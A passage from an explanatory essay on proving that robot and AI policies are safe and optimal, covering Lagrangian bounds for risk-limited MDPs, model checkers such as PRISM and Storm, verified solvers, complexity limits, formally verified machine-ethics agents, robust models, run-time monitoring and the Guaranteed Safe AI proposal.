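An upper bound that ignores the safety limit is still valid, but it may be too high to be useful. If the care robot's collision risk may be at most 0.05, the coin toss between the two routes is worth 5.5, while the unconstrained upper bound is 7. To get a better bound, we can drop the limit and charge a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of risk. For every feasible policy π:

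V(s₀, π) ≤ V(s₀, π) + λ · [0.05 − risk(π)] ≤ max over all π′ of [V(s₀, π′) − λ · risk(π′)] + 0.05λ

The first inequality holds because the risk of a feasible policy is at most 0.05, so the added term is never negative. The second holds because π is one of the policies in the maximum. The maximum no longer involves a risk limit, so one can bound it with a function U as before, after subtracting λ from the utility of a collision. For the care robot, the right-hand side is max(7 − 0.1λ, 4) + 0.05λ.

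| Price λ | Upper bound on every feasible policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 + 0 = 7 |
| 20 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 30 | 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 |
| 40 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

Every row gives a valid upper bound, and the lowest is the most informative. With a Lagrange multiplier of 30, the bound equals the value of the coin toss, which proves that no feasible policy is better. A penalty of 30 could not single out the coin toss, because all policies tied.

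This is an instance of linear programming duality. The multiplier on the safety constraint and the values of U are the unknowns of a second linear program, whose minimum equals the maximum of the original one. If lotteries are allowed, some multiplier therefore always gives a bound equal to the value of the best feasible policy. Without lotteries, the care robot's best feasible policy is the long way, worth 4, but no multiplier gives a bound below 5.5. Proving that the long way is optimal then requires another method, such as checking both routes.

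Penalties on risk can also show whether a local search has found an optimal policy. In the earlier example of the robot that passes two wards, the first shortcut gains 1 unit at a risk of 0.04 and the second gains 3 units at a risk of 0.05. If the risks add up and may total at most 0.05, a penalty of 40 per unit of risk gives an upper bound of 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 on the gain. The first shortcut contributes 0 because its penalty exceeds its gain, the second contributes 3 − 2 = 1, and the allowed risk contributes 40 × 0.05 = 2. A search stuck at a gain of 1 may therefore be missing up to 2 units. The policy that takes only the second shortcut is optimal because it reaches the bound within the risk limit.

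### Proving that requirements conflict

The same method can prove that no policy meets a set of requirements. Suppose the hospital wants the medicine to arrive on time with probability at least 0.5 and still allows a collision risk of at most 0.05. Let each policy's score be its probability of on-time delivery minus nine times its probability of a collision. The shortcut scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and the long way scores 0, so no lottery between them can score more than 0. A policy that met both requirements would score at least 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, so no such policy exists.

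*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) turned linear programming methods of this kind into algorithms that output a certificate with each answer. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extended them to a large class of temporal properties, including requirements about what happens infinitely often. The method can certify either that some policy meets all the requirements or that every policy fails at least one. It can also find a small part of the model that meets the requirements even if every run that leaves it counts as a failure. Engineers can study this part to see why the requirements can be met.

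### Multi-objective model checking

Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can handle several requirements at once. A user can ask whether a single policy meets them all, or how high one quantity can go while the others stay within bounds. The user can also ask for the Pareto curve, the set of results where improving one quantity would make another worse.

The method that Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012) describe in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* and built into PRISM repeats these steps:

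1. Give each objective a weight and find the policy with the highest weighted sum.
2. Record how well this policy does on each objective. Lotteries between the recorded policies can achieve any mixture of their results.
3. Rule out every combination of results with a higher weighted sum, since no policy can achieve it.
4. Choose new weights, and stop when the requirements are either achievable by a lottery or ruled out.

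In one example, the first policy reaches two goals with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and the second reaches them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Neither policy meets requirements of at least 0.2 and 0.7, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives 0.25 and 0.75. Requirements of 0.4 and 0.7 are impossible, because no policy scores more than 0.5 when the goals are weighted equally, and meeting both requirements would take a score of at least 0.55. If the second goal must have a probability of at least 0.7, the best achievable probability for the first is 0.3. The resulting controller chooses randomly between the two policies once, at the start, and then follows the chosen policy throughout.

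On the benchmarks tested, this method ran up to 150 times faster than linear programming and handled models more than ten times larger. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with model size, but it was usually small in practice.

For tasks without a time limit, the method requires non-negative rewards, which is a problem for a utility function that assigns negative values to harms. The care robot's designers could add 20 to the utility of every outcome, giving 30 for delivery on time, 24 for late delivery and 0 for a collision. This does not change how policies compare, because every trip has exactly one outcome. If rewards came at every step, adding a constant to each would favour longer runs.

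When a model is too large to explore completely, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) instead sample policies and simulate them (*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*). Their method eventually converges to a statistically sound band around the Pareto curve. With a fixed budget, their heuristics approximate the curve from below, which shows what is achievable but does not rule out a better policy.

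### Why a solver can stop too early

Most model checkers use value iteration instead of linear programming. To find the probability of reaching a target state, value iteration starts with an estimate of 1 for that state and 0 for every other, then repeatedly recalculates each state's estimate from those of its successors. Traditionally, it stopped once the estimates hardly changed between rounds.

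That rule can give completely wrong answers. Suppose the care robot is waiting in a doorway. In each second, there is a one-in-ten-million chance that someone walks into the robot and an equal chance that the way clears. Otherwise the robot keeps waiting. The probability of a collision is 0.5, because the two events are equally likely to come first. But the first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000001. A program that stops when the change is below one millionth would stop here and report a risk of one in ten million. Because the estimates approach the true value from below, the error makes the robot look safer than it is.

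According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule for value iteration until about a decade earlier. Two groups then independently found the remedy, now called interval iteration. It adds a second sequence of estimates that starts at 1 and approaches the true value from above, and it stops when the two sequences are close enough. In the doorway example, the first round gives an interval from 0.0000001 to 0.9999999, so the program continues. It needs about 69 million rounds to narrow the interval to a width of one millionth.

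*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) often converges faster by also using the probability that a run is still undecided. After one round in the doorway, half of the decided runs have ended in a collision. In the undecided runs, the robot is back in the same position as before, so the probability of a collision is exactly 0.5.

The upper sequence can also get stuck above the true value. Suppose a robot outside a locked room can either wait or ring a bell. Ringing gets it in with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it locked out for good. Waiting leaves the robot where it is, so the upper estimate stays at its initial value of 1 and never falls to 0.9. Interval iteration avoids this by first merging each group of states in which the robot could stay forever, known as an end component, into a single state.

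### Checking the solver

A correct method on paper does not guarantee a correct program. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues report in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration had an omission that affected only one of 78 benchmark models. They also found that an existing implementation of interval iteration never finished on some inputs.

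They therefore proved interval iteration correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The proof extends from the mathematics of MDPs to low-level code. It also covers rounding errors, because the code always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Earlier verified solvers used exact arithmetic and were much slower than ordinary tools. The new code was about as fast as unverified programs on 49 benchmark problems with 1 million to 100 million states, and every run finished within ten minutes. The proof guarantees that the true probability lies between the two bounds. The rounded bounds also came close together in every test, although the proof does not guarantee this.

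One can also check the solver's answers without verifying the solver itself. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, 2025) made Storm produce certificates based on Bellman inequalities and proved in Isabelle that their checker accepts only valid ones.

An upper bound on the highest achievable probability of an event can be proved with the inequality alone, but a lower bound also requires evidence of progress. In the example with the bell, the equation x = max(x, 0.9) holds for x = 1 as well as for x = 0.9, so a checker that tested only the equation could accept a certificate claiming that the robot can get in with certainty. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore give each state a number that bounds its distance from the goal, counting only actions that preserve the claimed probability. For x = 1, the only such action is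 waiting, which never brings the robot closer, so the checker rejects the certificate. For x = 0.9, ringing the bell also counts, and it can reach the goal in one step.

Valid certificates were obtained for 396 of 447 benchmark problems, with a relative difference of at most one millionth between the upper and lower bounds.

| Size of the model | Producing a certificate | Running the verified checker |
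|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 states | Usually under a minute | A few seconds |
| Up to 1 million states | Varies | Usually under 30 seconds |
| Over 10 million states | Usually exceeds the 15-minute limit | – |

Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the new code during development. A solver can change without a new correctness proof if its answers still pass the checker. However, the checker has to read the whole model, and reading files took up much of its time. In both projects, the programs that build the MDP from a human-readable description remain unverified, so a mistake there could produce a valid proof about the wrong model.

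Neither project directly covers maximising utility within a risk limit, but one could combine the price method with the checker that Chatterjee and colleagues built. With a price of 30, a collision is worth −50. Adding 50 to each outcome gives 60, 54 and 0, and both routes are then worth 54. The checker could certify 54 as an upper bound. Subtracting 50 and adding 30 × 0.05 gives 5.5, the bound that proves the coin toss optimal. A separate check would have to confirm the coin toss's utility and risk.

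### How hard the problem becomes

| Problem | Difficulty of finding the best policy |
|---|---|
| Finite MDP without a limit | Polynomial time |
| Limit on expected cost, lotteries allowed | Polynomial time |
| Limit on expected cost, no lotteries | NP-hard |
| Cost limit that must hold at every moment | NP-hard |
| Partial observation, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Partial observation, unlimited number of steps | Undecidable |

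Every known method for solving NP-hard problems takes exponential time in the worst case. A classic example is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it to show that a cost limit at every moment makes planning NP-hard even with one state and two actions. At each step the agent takes or leaves an item, whose value counts as reward and whose weight counts as cost. With two or more such limits, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard.

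The knapsack problem also explains why lotteries make planning easier. Suppose a robot can take any of 40 shortcuts, each with its own gain and risk, but the total risk must stay within a fixed limit. With lotteries, it can take the shortcuts in order of gain per unit of risk until the next one would exceed the limit, then take that one with a probability that uses up the remaining risk. Without lotteries, it has to compare combinations of shortcuts, and there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

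Optimality can also be harder to prove when policies may not choose actions at random. Most computer scientists believe that, for some problems of this kind, no short certificate can show that no better policy exists. The approximation algorithm in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* offers a compromise. Whether such an algorithm existed for expected-cost limits had been open for nearly 25 years.

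A strict prohibition avoids this difficulty, since the planner can delete the forbidden actions. With a shared budget, one can record the remaining amount in the state, but *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) notes that the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of resources.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still take too long on a large model. *Strategy Synthesis for Autonomous Agents using PRISM* (Giaquinta, Hoffmann and colleagues) computes optimal search routes for a drone that looks for hidden objects and must return to base to recharge.

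| Search area | Objects | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1 | 403,298 | 1.2 seconds |
| 5 × 4 | 1 | 5,332,892 | 15 seconds |
| 6 × 4 | 1 | 64,541,199 | 197 seconds |
| 6 × 4 | 2 | 149,723,921 | 515 seconds |

Adding four cells multiplies the number of states by 12 or 13, mainly because the model has to record which cells the drone has searched. The effort can still be worthwhile. In a related task with a fixed search path, a controller that recharged only when the battery fell below a threshold had an expected mission time of 285.8. The optimal controller, which usually recharged when near the base, had an expected time of 138.0 and a higher chance of success.

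### When the state is hidden

The drone does not know where the objects are, so its task is naturally modelled as a POMDP. PRISM's prototype for POMDPs could not handle models of this size. Giaquinta and colleagues instead recorded the unexplored cells and set the probability of finding an object in each one to the number of remaining objects divided by the number of unexplored cells. This turned the drone's belief into an ordinary state, so the problem became an MDP.

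Such a shortcut is not always available, and settling for a near-optimal policy does not always remove the difficulty. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy close to the best among those that react only to the current observation. The same holds for policies that may also depend on the time.

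When the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case, but a proof may still be possible in a particular case. Volk and colleagues use Storm to calculate upper and lower bounds on the best chance of winning a version of Orchard in which someone secretly steals fruit before the game begins. If the players could see what was missing, their best chance would be about 0.666. For players who cannot see it, the two bounds agree at about 0.660, so a policy that achieves this value is optimal to the printed precision.

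### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, applies results like these to moral theories and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He begins with a salad bar where ingredients can taste good separately but terrible together. Thirty ingredients allow over a billion possible salads, which would take about 34 years to imagine at one per second. Moral choices can have the same structure, because the value of several actions together may differ from the sum of their separate values.

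A kindergarten with more children than babysitters is closer to care work. An unsupervised child may get into mischief, and the staff lose track of what that child is doing. This is an example of the restless bandit problem, in which options keep changing while the agent attends to others. Stenseke reports that even deciding whether the best achievable reward is above zero is PSPACE-hard, which also rules out approximation guarantees. Guarantees become possible if the limit on how many children can receive attention only has to hold on average. But a kindergarten can never use more staff than it has present, so meeting the limit on average may not be good enough.

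These results are strong evidence that no machine could find the best action in every situation someone might describe. A particular robot may still have a provably optimal policy for a particular model. Stenseke acknowledges that simpler task descriptions and prior knowledge can make learning much more practical. He suggests asking which restrictions make consequentialist decisions manageable and how close the resulting decisions come to the ideal. An optimality gap measures that closeness for a given model.

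He also suggests that consequentialism may work better as a theoretical ideal than as a decision procedure. Many utilitarians already accept this distinction, as Cloos did. Designers still have to choose a procedure, and a bound on how far it falls short of the ideal is more useful to them than knowing that perfection is impossible in general.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

All the certificates so far assume known probabilities. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) instead bounds how much a policy could lose in any model within a given set. It also covers policies that let the agent choose among several permitted actions. Its simpler bound subtracts the policy's value in the least favourable model from the best value achievable in the most favourable one.

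Suppose the shortcut's collision risk p is between 0.08 and 0.12, and there is no safety limit. The shortcut's value, 10 − 30p, then lies between 6.4 and 7.6, so the simple bound on its loss is 1.2. Yet the shortcut beats the long way throughout this range, so its true loss is 0. No choice of policy can bring the simple bound below a certain minimum, which is 1.2 in this example. The paper's sharper bound compares the two policies in the same model, so the rewards they share cancel.

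If the probabilities are unknown, a learning system has to estimate them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policy certificates, which use the data so far to bound how far the current policy is from the optimum. The bound holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A designer could wait to deploy the robot until the bound is low enough. Efficient methods exist for models with a manageable number of states and actions.

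*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that samples alone cannot, in general, certify that an agent will reach its goal with probability one. However many trips a robot completes, there may still be a tiny chance that it will fall into a trap it cannot escape. Certification becomes possible if one knows a minimum value for every non-zero transition probability. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, for example, the chance of missing a given one in 1,000 tries is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. But the designer has to justify the minimum on grounds other than the samples.

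### Neural-network policies

One can bound the optimality gap of a neural network policy even if the network has far too many parameters for anyone to understand how it chooses actions. If the model is finite and small enough, one can query the network for its action in every state, build the resulting Markov chain, and calculate the policy's exact utility and risk. The price method gives the upper bound, which does not depend on the network.

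If the model is too large for that but easy to simulate, trials can replace the exact calculation. Suppose a network controls the care robot for 10,000 simulated trips, with 350 collisions and an average utility of 5.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true collision risk is at most 0.047 and the true expected utility is at least 4.68, each with 95% confidence. Since no feasible policy exceeds 5.5, we can be at least 90% confident that the network's policy is both within the risk limit and at most 0.82 units short of the best. This statistical guarantee applies to the simulated model and still requires a proved upper bound.

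Finding that bound is difficult when states vary continuously, because nobody can check the Bellman inequality separately at infinitely many points. Baier and colleagues mention certificates based on martingales as an important tool for infinite state spaces. For safety, such a certificate can be a non-negative function whose expected value never rises as the system runs and which is at least 1 at every collision. The probability of a collision is then at most the function's starting value. A proof has to establish these conditions over whole regions of states. This would show that the policy is safe, but proving it optimal requires a further inequality covering every action the network could have chosen instead.

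*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) constructs test tasks together with their optimal policies, rather than finding the policies afterwards. The proof of optimality uses the Bellman residual, which is the amount by which an action's immediate and later costs exceed the lowest total cost claimed for the state. If the residual is zero for the policy's own actions and never negative for any other, the policy is optimal. Researchers withhold the optimal policy until the evaluation, then measure how far a learned policy falls short of it.

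This gives an exact standard for comparing learning algorithms, provided the certificate has a full mathematical proof. Where a full proof is not possible, the benchmark checks numerically that the residual is within a small tolerance at a declared set of points, which leaves the points in between unproved. A learning algorithm that comes close to the optimum on these tasks may still do badly in a hospital, where the best policy is unknown and the designers would need a separate upper bound.

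## What has been proved about robots and their software?

A certificate can show that a policy is the best feasible one in a model, but a robot runs a program, so someone must also show that the program makes the intended choices. According to Dyoub and Lisi's *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), most work on implementing machine ethics is evaluated informally or not at all, and very few researchers support their claims with a formal proof. One exception is a series of projects in which Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues have model-checked the part of a robot's program that makes moral choices.

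### The consequence engine

In 2014, Alan Winfield and colleagues built a robot with a consequence engine, a component that simulates each action the robot could take next and compares the predicted outcomes. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe the test case. A person is walking towards a hole in the ground, and the robot can get in the way. The engine gives the person and the robot separate scores: 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. It then applies a simple rule:

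1. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose an action that keeps the robot safe.
2. Otherwise, choose an action with the lowest score for the person.

Suppose the person will fall into the hole unless the robot blocks the way. Carrying on scores 10 for the person and blocking scores 4, so the robot blocks the way and accepts a collision that it would normally avoid. Minimising the total score for both parties would often lead to the same choice, but not if the robot had to fall into the hole to stop the person. The rule would still make the robot block the way, although blocking would then score 4 + 10 = 14 in total and carrying on would score only 10.

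The rule also does not account for probability. If the person had only a 30% chance of falling, the expected score for carrying on would be 3, which is better than a certain collision. The engine would still cause the collision, because it treats its prediction as certain.

In the experiments, small robots stood in for both the rescuer and the people. The rescuer never fell into the hole, and it diverted a single "person" every time. When two people were heading for the hole, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

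### Checking the engine's program

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine as an agent program, in which the robot's beliefs, goals and actions are explicit data that a model checker can inspect. A belief is a stored statement, such as "person 1 is in danger". Their model checker, AJPF, runs the Java program itself through every possible execution, so nobody has to write a separate model of it. But this new program differed from the Python program on the real robots.

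The new engine keeps the actions with the least total harm to people, and among those, the ones with the least harm to the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. The goal therefore affects the choice only when actions tie on both kinds of harm, as under the strict priorities described earlier.

The test world was a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot could move in a straight line to any square, and at each step each of two people moved towards the hole with probability 0.5. Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They also proved that if the robot believes someone is in danger and has a safe path to them, that person does not fall. They could not prove that nobody ever falls, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person. A calculation with the model checker PRISM showed that the first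 person never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875.

That figure is so high because of the robot's first move. Nobody is in danger yet, so the robot goes to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. From there the hole blocks its way to the second person. The engine looks only one action ahead, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot foresee when an action will lead to a situation where every option is unethical. They also note that it cannot rank the robot's destruction above a minor harm to a person, such as the robot coming too close. It judges an outcome the same way in every context, depends on the quality of its simulator, and uses priorities set by its designers.

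They also tested the engine without the grid. The model checker gave it four abstract actions and attached every combination of four bad outcomes to each: a person falls, the robot falls, a person collides or the robot collides. That makes 16 combinations per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 in all. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. This holds whatever the simulator predicts, so it doesn't show that the predictions are right.

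### The most ethical available plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, proved a similar result about an agent that chooses between plans. The designers rank a list of ethical concerns by seriousness. Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, summarises the ordering. One plan is worse than another in any of these cases:

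- It violates a concern and the other plan violates none.
- The worst concern that only it violates is more serious than the worst concern that only the other violates.
- Those two concerns are equally serious, but it violates more concerns.

In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft on the ground can turn left, which damages the aircraft and airport hardware, or turn right, which damages the aircraft and might hit people. Both plans damage the aircraft, so they are compared on their other harms. Endangering people is worse than damaging hardware, so turning right is worse. Continuing straight ahead risks a collision with a manned aircraft, so the aircraft turns left.

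The theorem is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan, to the best of its beliefs. If the planner never suggests an empty field for an emergency landing, the most ethical plan available may be to land on a public road. If the camera misses a group of people in the field, the aircraft may land on them and the theorem would still hold. The agent also compares plans using the ranking of concerns rather than total well-being. Landing among fifty people violates the same concern as landing near one, so the ranking treats the two plans as equal.

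One could prove the same kind of theorem for a utilitarian agent by replacing the ordering with expected utility. The theorem would show that the agent chooses the plan on its list with the highest expected utility, according to its own estimates. This is much easier to prove than global optimality because the program only has to compare a few numbers correctly, but the proof would not show that the list contains the best plan.

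Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, use a similar ordering in a short C program. It counts violations at each level of priority, starting from the top, and reports a tie when two actions have the same counts at every level. Designers can mark a rule as hard, which places it above all the others. In the paper's illustrative settings, non-discrimination is hard, while protection of life is only the highest ordinary priority, so the program would rank an action that endangers a life above one that discriminates in a trivial way. A proof that the program follows its ordering would not reveal this.

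### The house that would not evacuate

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a mistake of this kind in their own work. They programmed a smart home that could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. Suppose a fire starts at night and people cannot find their way out in the dark.

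| Action | Are people safe? | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | no | 0 |
| Turn on the lights | no | −1 |
| Tell people to evacuate | no | 0 |
| Do both | yes | −1 + 10 = 9 |

The utilitarian rule selects the last option. But the house followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to something good. The lights had negative utility and were a means of getting people out, so the principle ruled out the only evacuation that would work.

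Dennis and Fisher had not noticed this when they wrote the model, and they argue that many people would have approved it. The developers could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate effect of the lights, so that the bad effect is no longer a means of escape. That change would not be enough in the simplified model they print, because double effect also requires an intended consequence with positive utility. The only intended consequence of evacuating is that people leave the house, which has no utility of its own, so the designers would also have to list people's safety as an intended consequence.

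In the slides, Dennis distinguishes three kinds of property that one can check.

| Kind of check | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Least-worst proof | The program always picks the least bad option according to its theory | The engine lets a person fall only if every action has that result |
| Sanity check | The program respects an overriding safety or legal requirement | The house always evacuates people in a fire |
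| Scenario test | The program makes the right choice in a particular case | The aircraft lands on a road only if no empty field is available |

Dennis and Fisher's paper instead separates least-worst proofs, which concern whether the program implements the theory correctly, from checks on whether the designers wrote down the right rules. The house could pass a least-worst proof because it applied double effect correctly, but it would fail the sanity check. For a machine that maximises utility, a proof of optimality is a least-worst proof, so it cannot show that the designers chose the wrong utilities.

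### A verified module on a real robot

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues put a decision module on a small humanoid robot and checked a model generated automatically from the module's code. A second robot played a person walking towards a dangerous object. The module compared possible tasks first by how far they kept the person from danger, then by whether they obeyed commands, and then by the robot's own safety. In the rescue trial, the robot mispredicted its travel time and met the "person" from the side instead of head-on, but the "person" still stopped in time.

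The cost of checking grew quickly with the number of tasks:

| Tasks to choose from | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,192 | 43–52 seconds |
| 3, any comparison results | – | Stopped after a week |
| 3, with consistent comparisons | 1,708,076 | 64–76 hours |

At first the model checker also tried impossible inputs, such as task 1 being better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. No task is best in such a circle, so the program selected none and failed the check that it always selects one. Bremner and colleagues then excluded circles from the inputs. This is safe if the comparisons use distances, but it makes the proof depend on a condition outside the program.

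### When the model is wrong

These proofs cover the program's choices given its inputs. If the care robot's program works perfectly but its model contains a wrong probability, the robot may still break its safety limit.

Designers can allow for this by replacing each uncertain probability with a range. In the resulting model, known as an uncertain or robust MDP, the robot maximises the utility it can be sure of:

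V(s) = max over actions a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · [ R(s′) + V(s′) ]

Here U(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities after taking action a in state s. Taking the minimum means assuming that the least favourable of them is correct.

Suppose 100 of an earlier robot's 1,000 trips through the ward ended in a collision. The collision probability p is then between about 0.08 and 0.12, with 95% confidence. Choosing between the two routes by a fair coin toss is optimal at p = 0.1, but at p = 0.12 it has a risk of 0.06, which exceeds the 0.05 limit. To stay within the limit for every p in the range, the robot may take the shortcut with probability at most 0.05 / 0.12, or about 0.417. The shortcut is worth at least 6.4 in this range, so this policy is worth at least 0.417 × 6.4 + 0.583 × 4 = 5. Both the utility and risk guarantees hold for every p in the range, but the guaranteed utility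 is 0.5 units lower than the 5.5 the robot could achieve if p were known to be 0.1.

The formula takes the minimum separately for each state and action, so it can overestimate the risk. Suppose the robot must pass through two wards, and visitors always crowd exactly one of them. The risk is 0.12 in the crowded ward and 0.08 in the other, so the true total risk is 1 − 0.88 × 0.92, or about 0.19. The formula treats both wards as crowded and gives about 0.23. The bound is valid, but it could lead the robot to reject an acceptable route.

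Probability ranges cannot account for events the model leaves out. If it has no state for a wet floor, no choice of probabilities will reveal the risk of slipping. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests a simple allowance for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is certain to be safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.95 for 50 steps but only 0.37 for 1,000. To raise it to 0.999 for 1,000 steps, ε must be about one in a million. The proof cannot supply a value for ε, so the designers have to justify one with other evidence.

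Perception errors cause similar problems. Suppose someone steps in front of the robot on 20% of trips, and its detector misses 5% of these people. Even with a proof that the robot stops whenever it detects someone, it will hit someone on 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of trips. A POMDP can include this error rate, but the rate may change with the lighting or people's clothes.

Most modern detectors are neural networks. Farrell and colleagues describe tools that can prove properties of trained networks, and a competition that compares them, but the tools still scale poorly to large networks and can prove only limited kinds of properties. It is also hard to specify formally what a correct detector should do. Engineers can instead specify safety for the whole system. For example, they may be able to define a safe distance between a car and other road users even if they cannot define which images show a pedestrian.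 They still need evidence of how often the detector's errors will cause the car to come closer than that.

### Monitoring at run time

A run-time monitor checks the robot while it works and raises an alarm if a requirement or an assumption fails. Unlike a shield, it can also detect changes in the world that mean a proof no longer applies.

Farrell and colleagues give an example of each use. In a simulated warehouse, a monitor checked that an overhead robot kept the required distance from a human operator. In a project on a robot arm that grasps space debris, monitors detected faults that engineers had introduced deliberately. The physical tests also revealed hardware limits affecting requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

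Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which software turns a single description of the assumptions into both the environment for the model checker and a monitor for the finished robot. If the monitor detects a broken assumption, the robot registers that it is now in an "unverified" state.

What the robot should do next depends on the situation. A care robot can often stop and call a nurse, unless it is in a narrow corridor where stopping would block a stretcher. A drone cannot safely switch off in mid-air. In a mine-inspection project that Farrell and colleagues describe, the drone retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. The engineers have to verify this backup behaviour too.

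Monitoring probabilities takes time. If the care robot's collision risk is 0.25 instead of 0.1, it will have about five collisions in 20 trips instead of two, but nobody would want to wait for that evidence. It would be better to monitor an early sign, such as the number of people in the ward, and have the robot switch to the long way when there are more people than the model covers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

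Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this kind of assurance to AI systems in general, including very capable ones. In their proposal, a "guaranteed safe" system has three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee. They place different versions of each component on a scale.

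| Component | Weakest version | Strongest version | Care robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Assumptions implicit in the training data | None needed, because the guarantee holds in every possible world | An MDP audited by experts |
| Specification | None | Everything that people might want | Collision probability at most 0.05 |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to check | A proved upper bound on the risk |

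The AI system can remain a black box as long as the verifier can establish that its behaviour, or each of its outputs, meets the specification.

The guarantee covers safety, not optimality. Dalrymple and colleagues allow only specifications that a system could satisfy completely, so that nothing is left to optimise once it has done so. This excludes an unbounded measure of how good the world is. A utilitarian could still use such a measure to choose among safe policies, but would need a separate proof that the choice was optimal.

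People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and checking that the specification holds for each one. This is like an uncertain MDP in which the probability of each action can be anything from 0 to 1. The guarantee is strong but can be impossible to achieve. If a patient could always step out too late for the robot to stop, no route through the ward would meet the specification.

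Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification works on fully specified systems of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Dickson adds that even with the rules, accurate enough models and data would be very difficult to obtain, and therefore urges extreme scepticism about claims that verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal just replaces one problem with another, that of showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time identifying threats directly.

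Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and give three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee. Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit. Finally, an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible.

The second reply is right, but it does not show that a full model is worth the extra effort compared with a list of likely threats. The third is weaker because a dangerous system only needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, while a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong. People might also be unable to audit the system's model.

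The objection is weaker when the relevant part of the world is small. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with tasks such as ensuring that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. By contrast, a specification for "never gives harmful advice" would need a model of much of human life.

### What exists in 2026

ARIA, a British research funding agency, has run a programme on this approach since 2024. It originally planned to fund specialised AI systems that would use its verification tools. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA cancelled that plan because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, the programme's current director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million went to the tools instead. The programme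 also gave less priority to the goal of having countries agree to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", because timely agreement had become less likely.

It is now developing open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and machine-checked proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where verified software components in an earlier American programme withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Robots in human environments are listed only as a possible later application.

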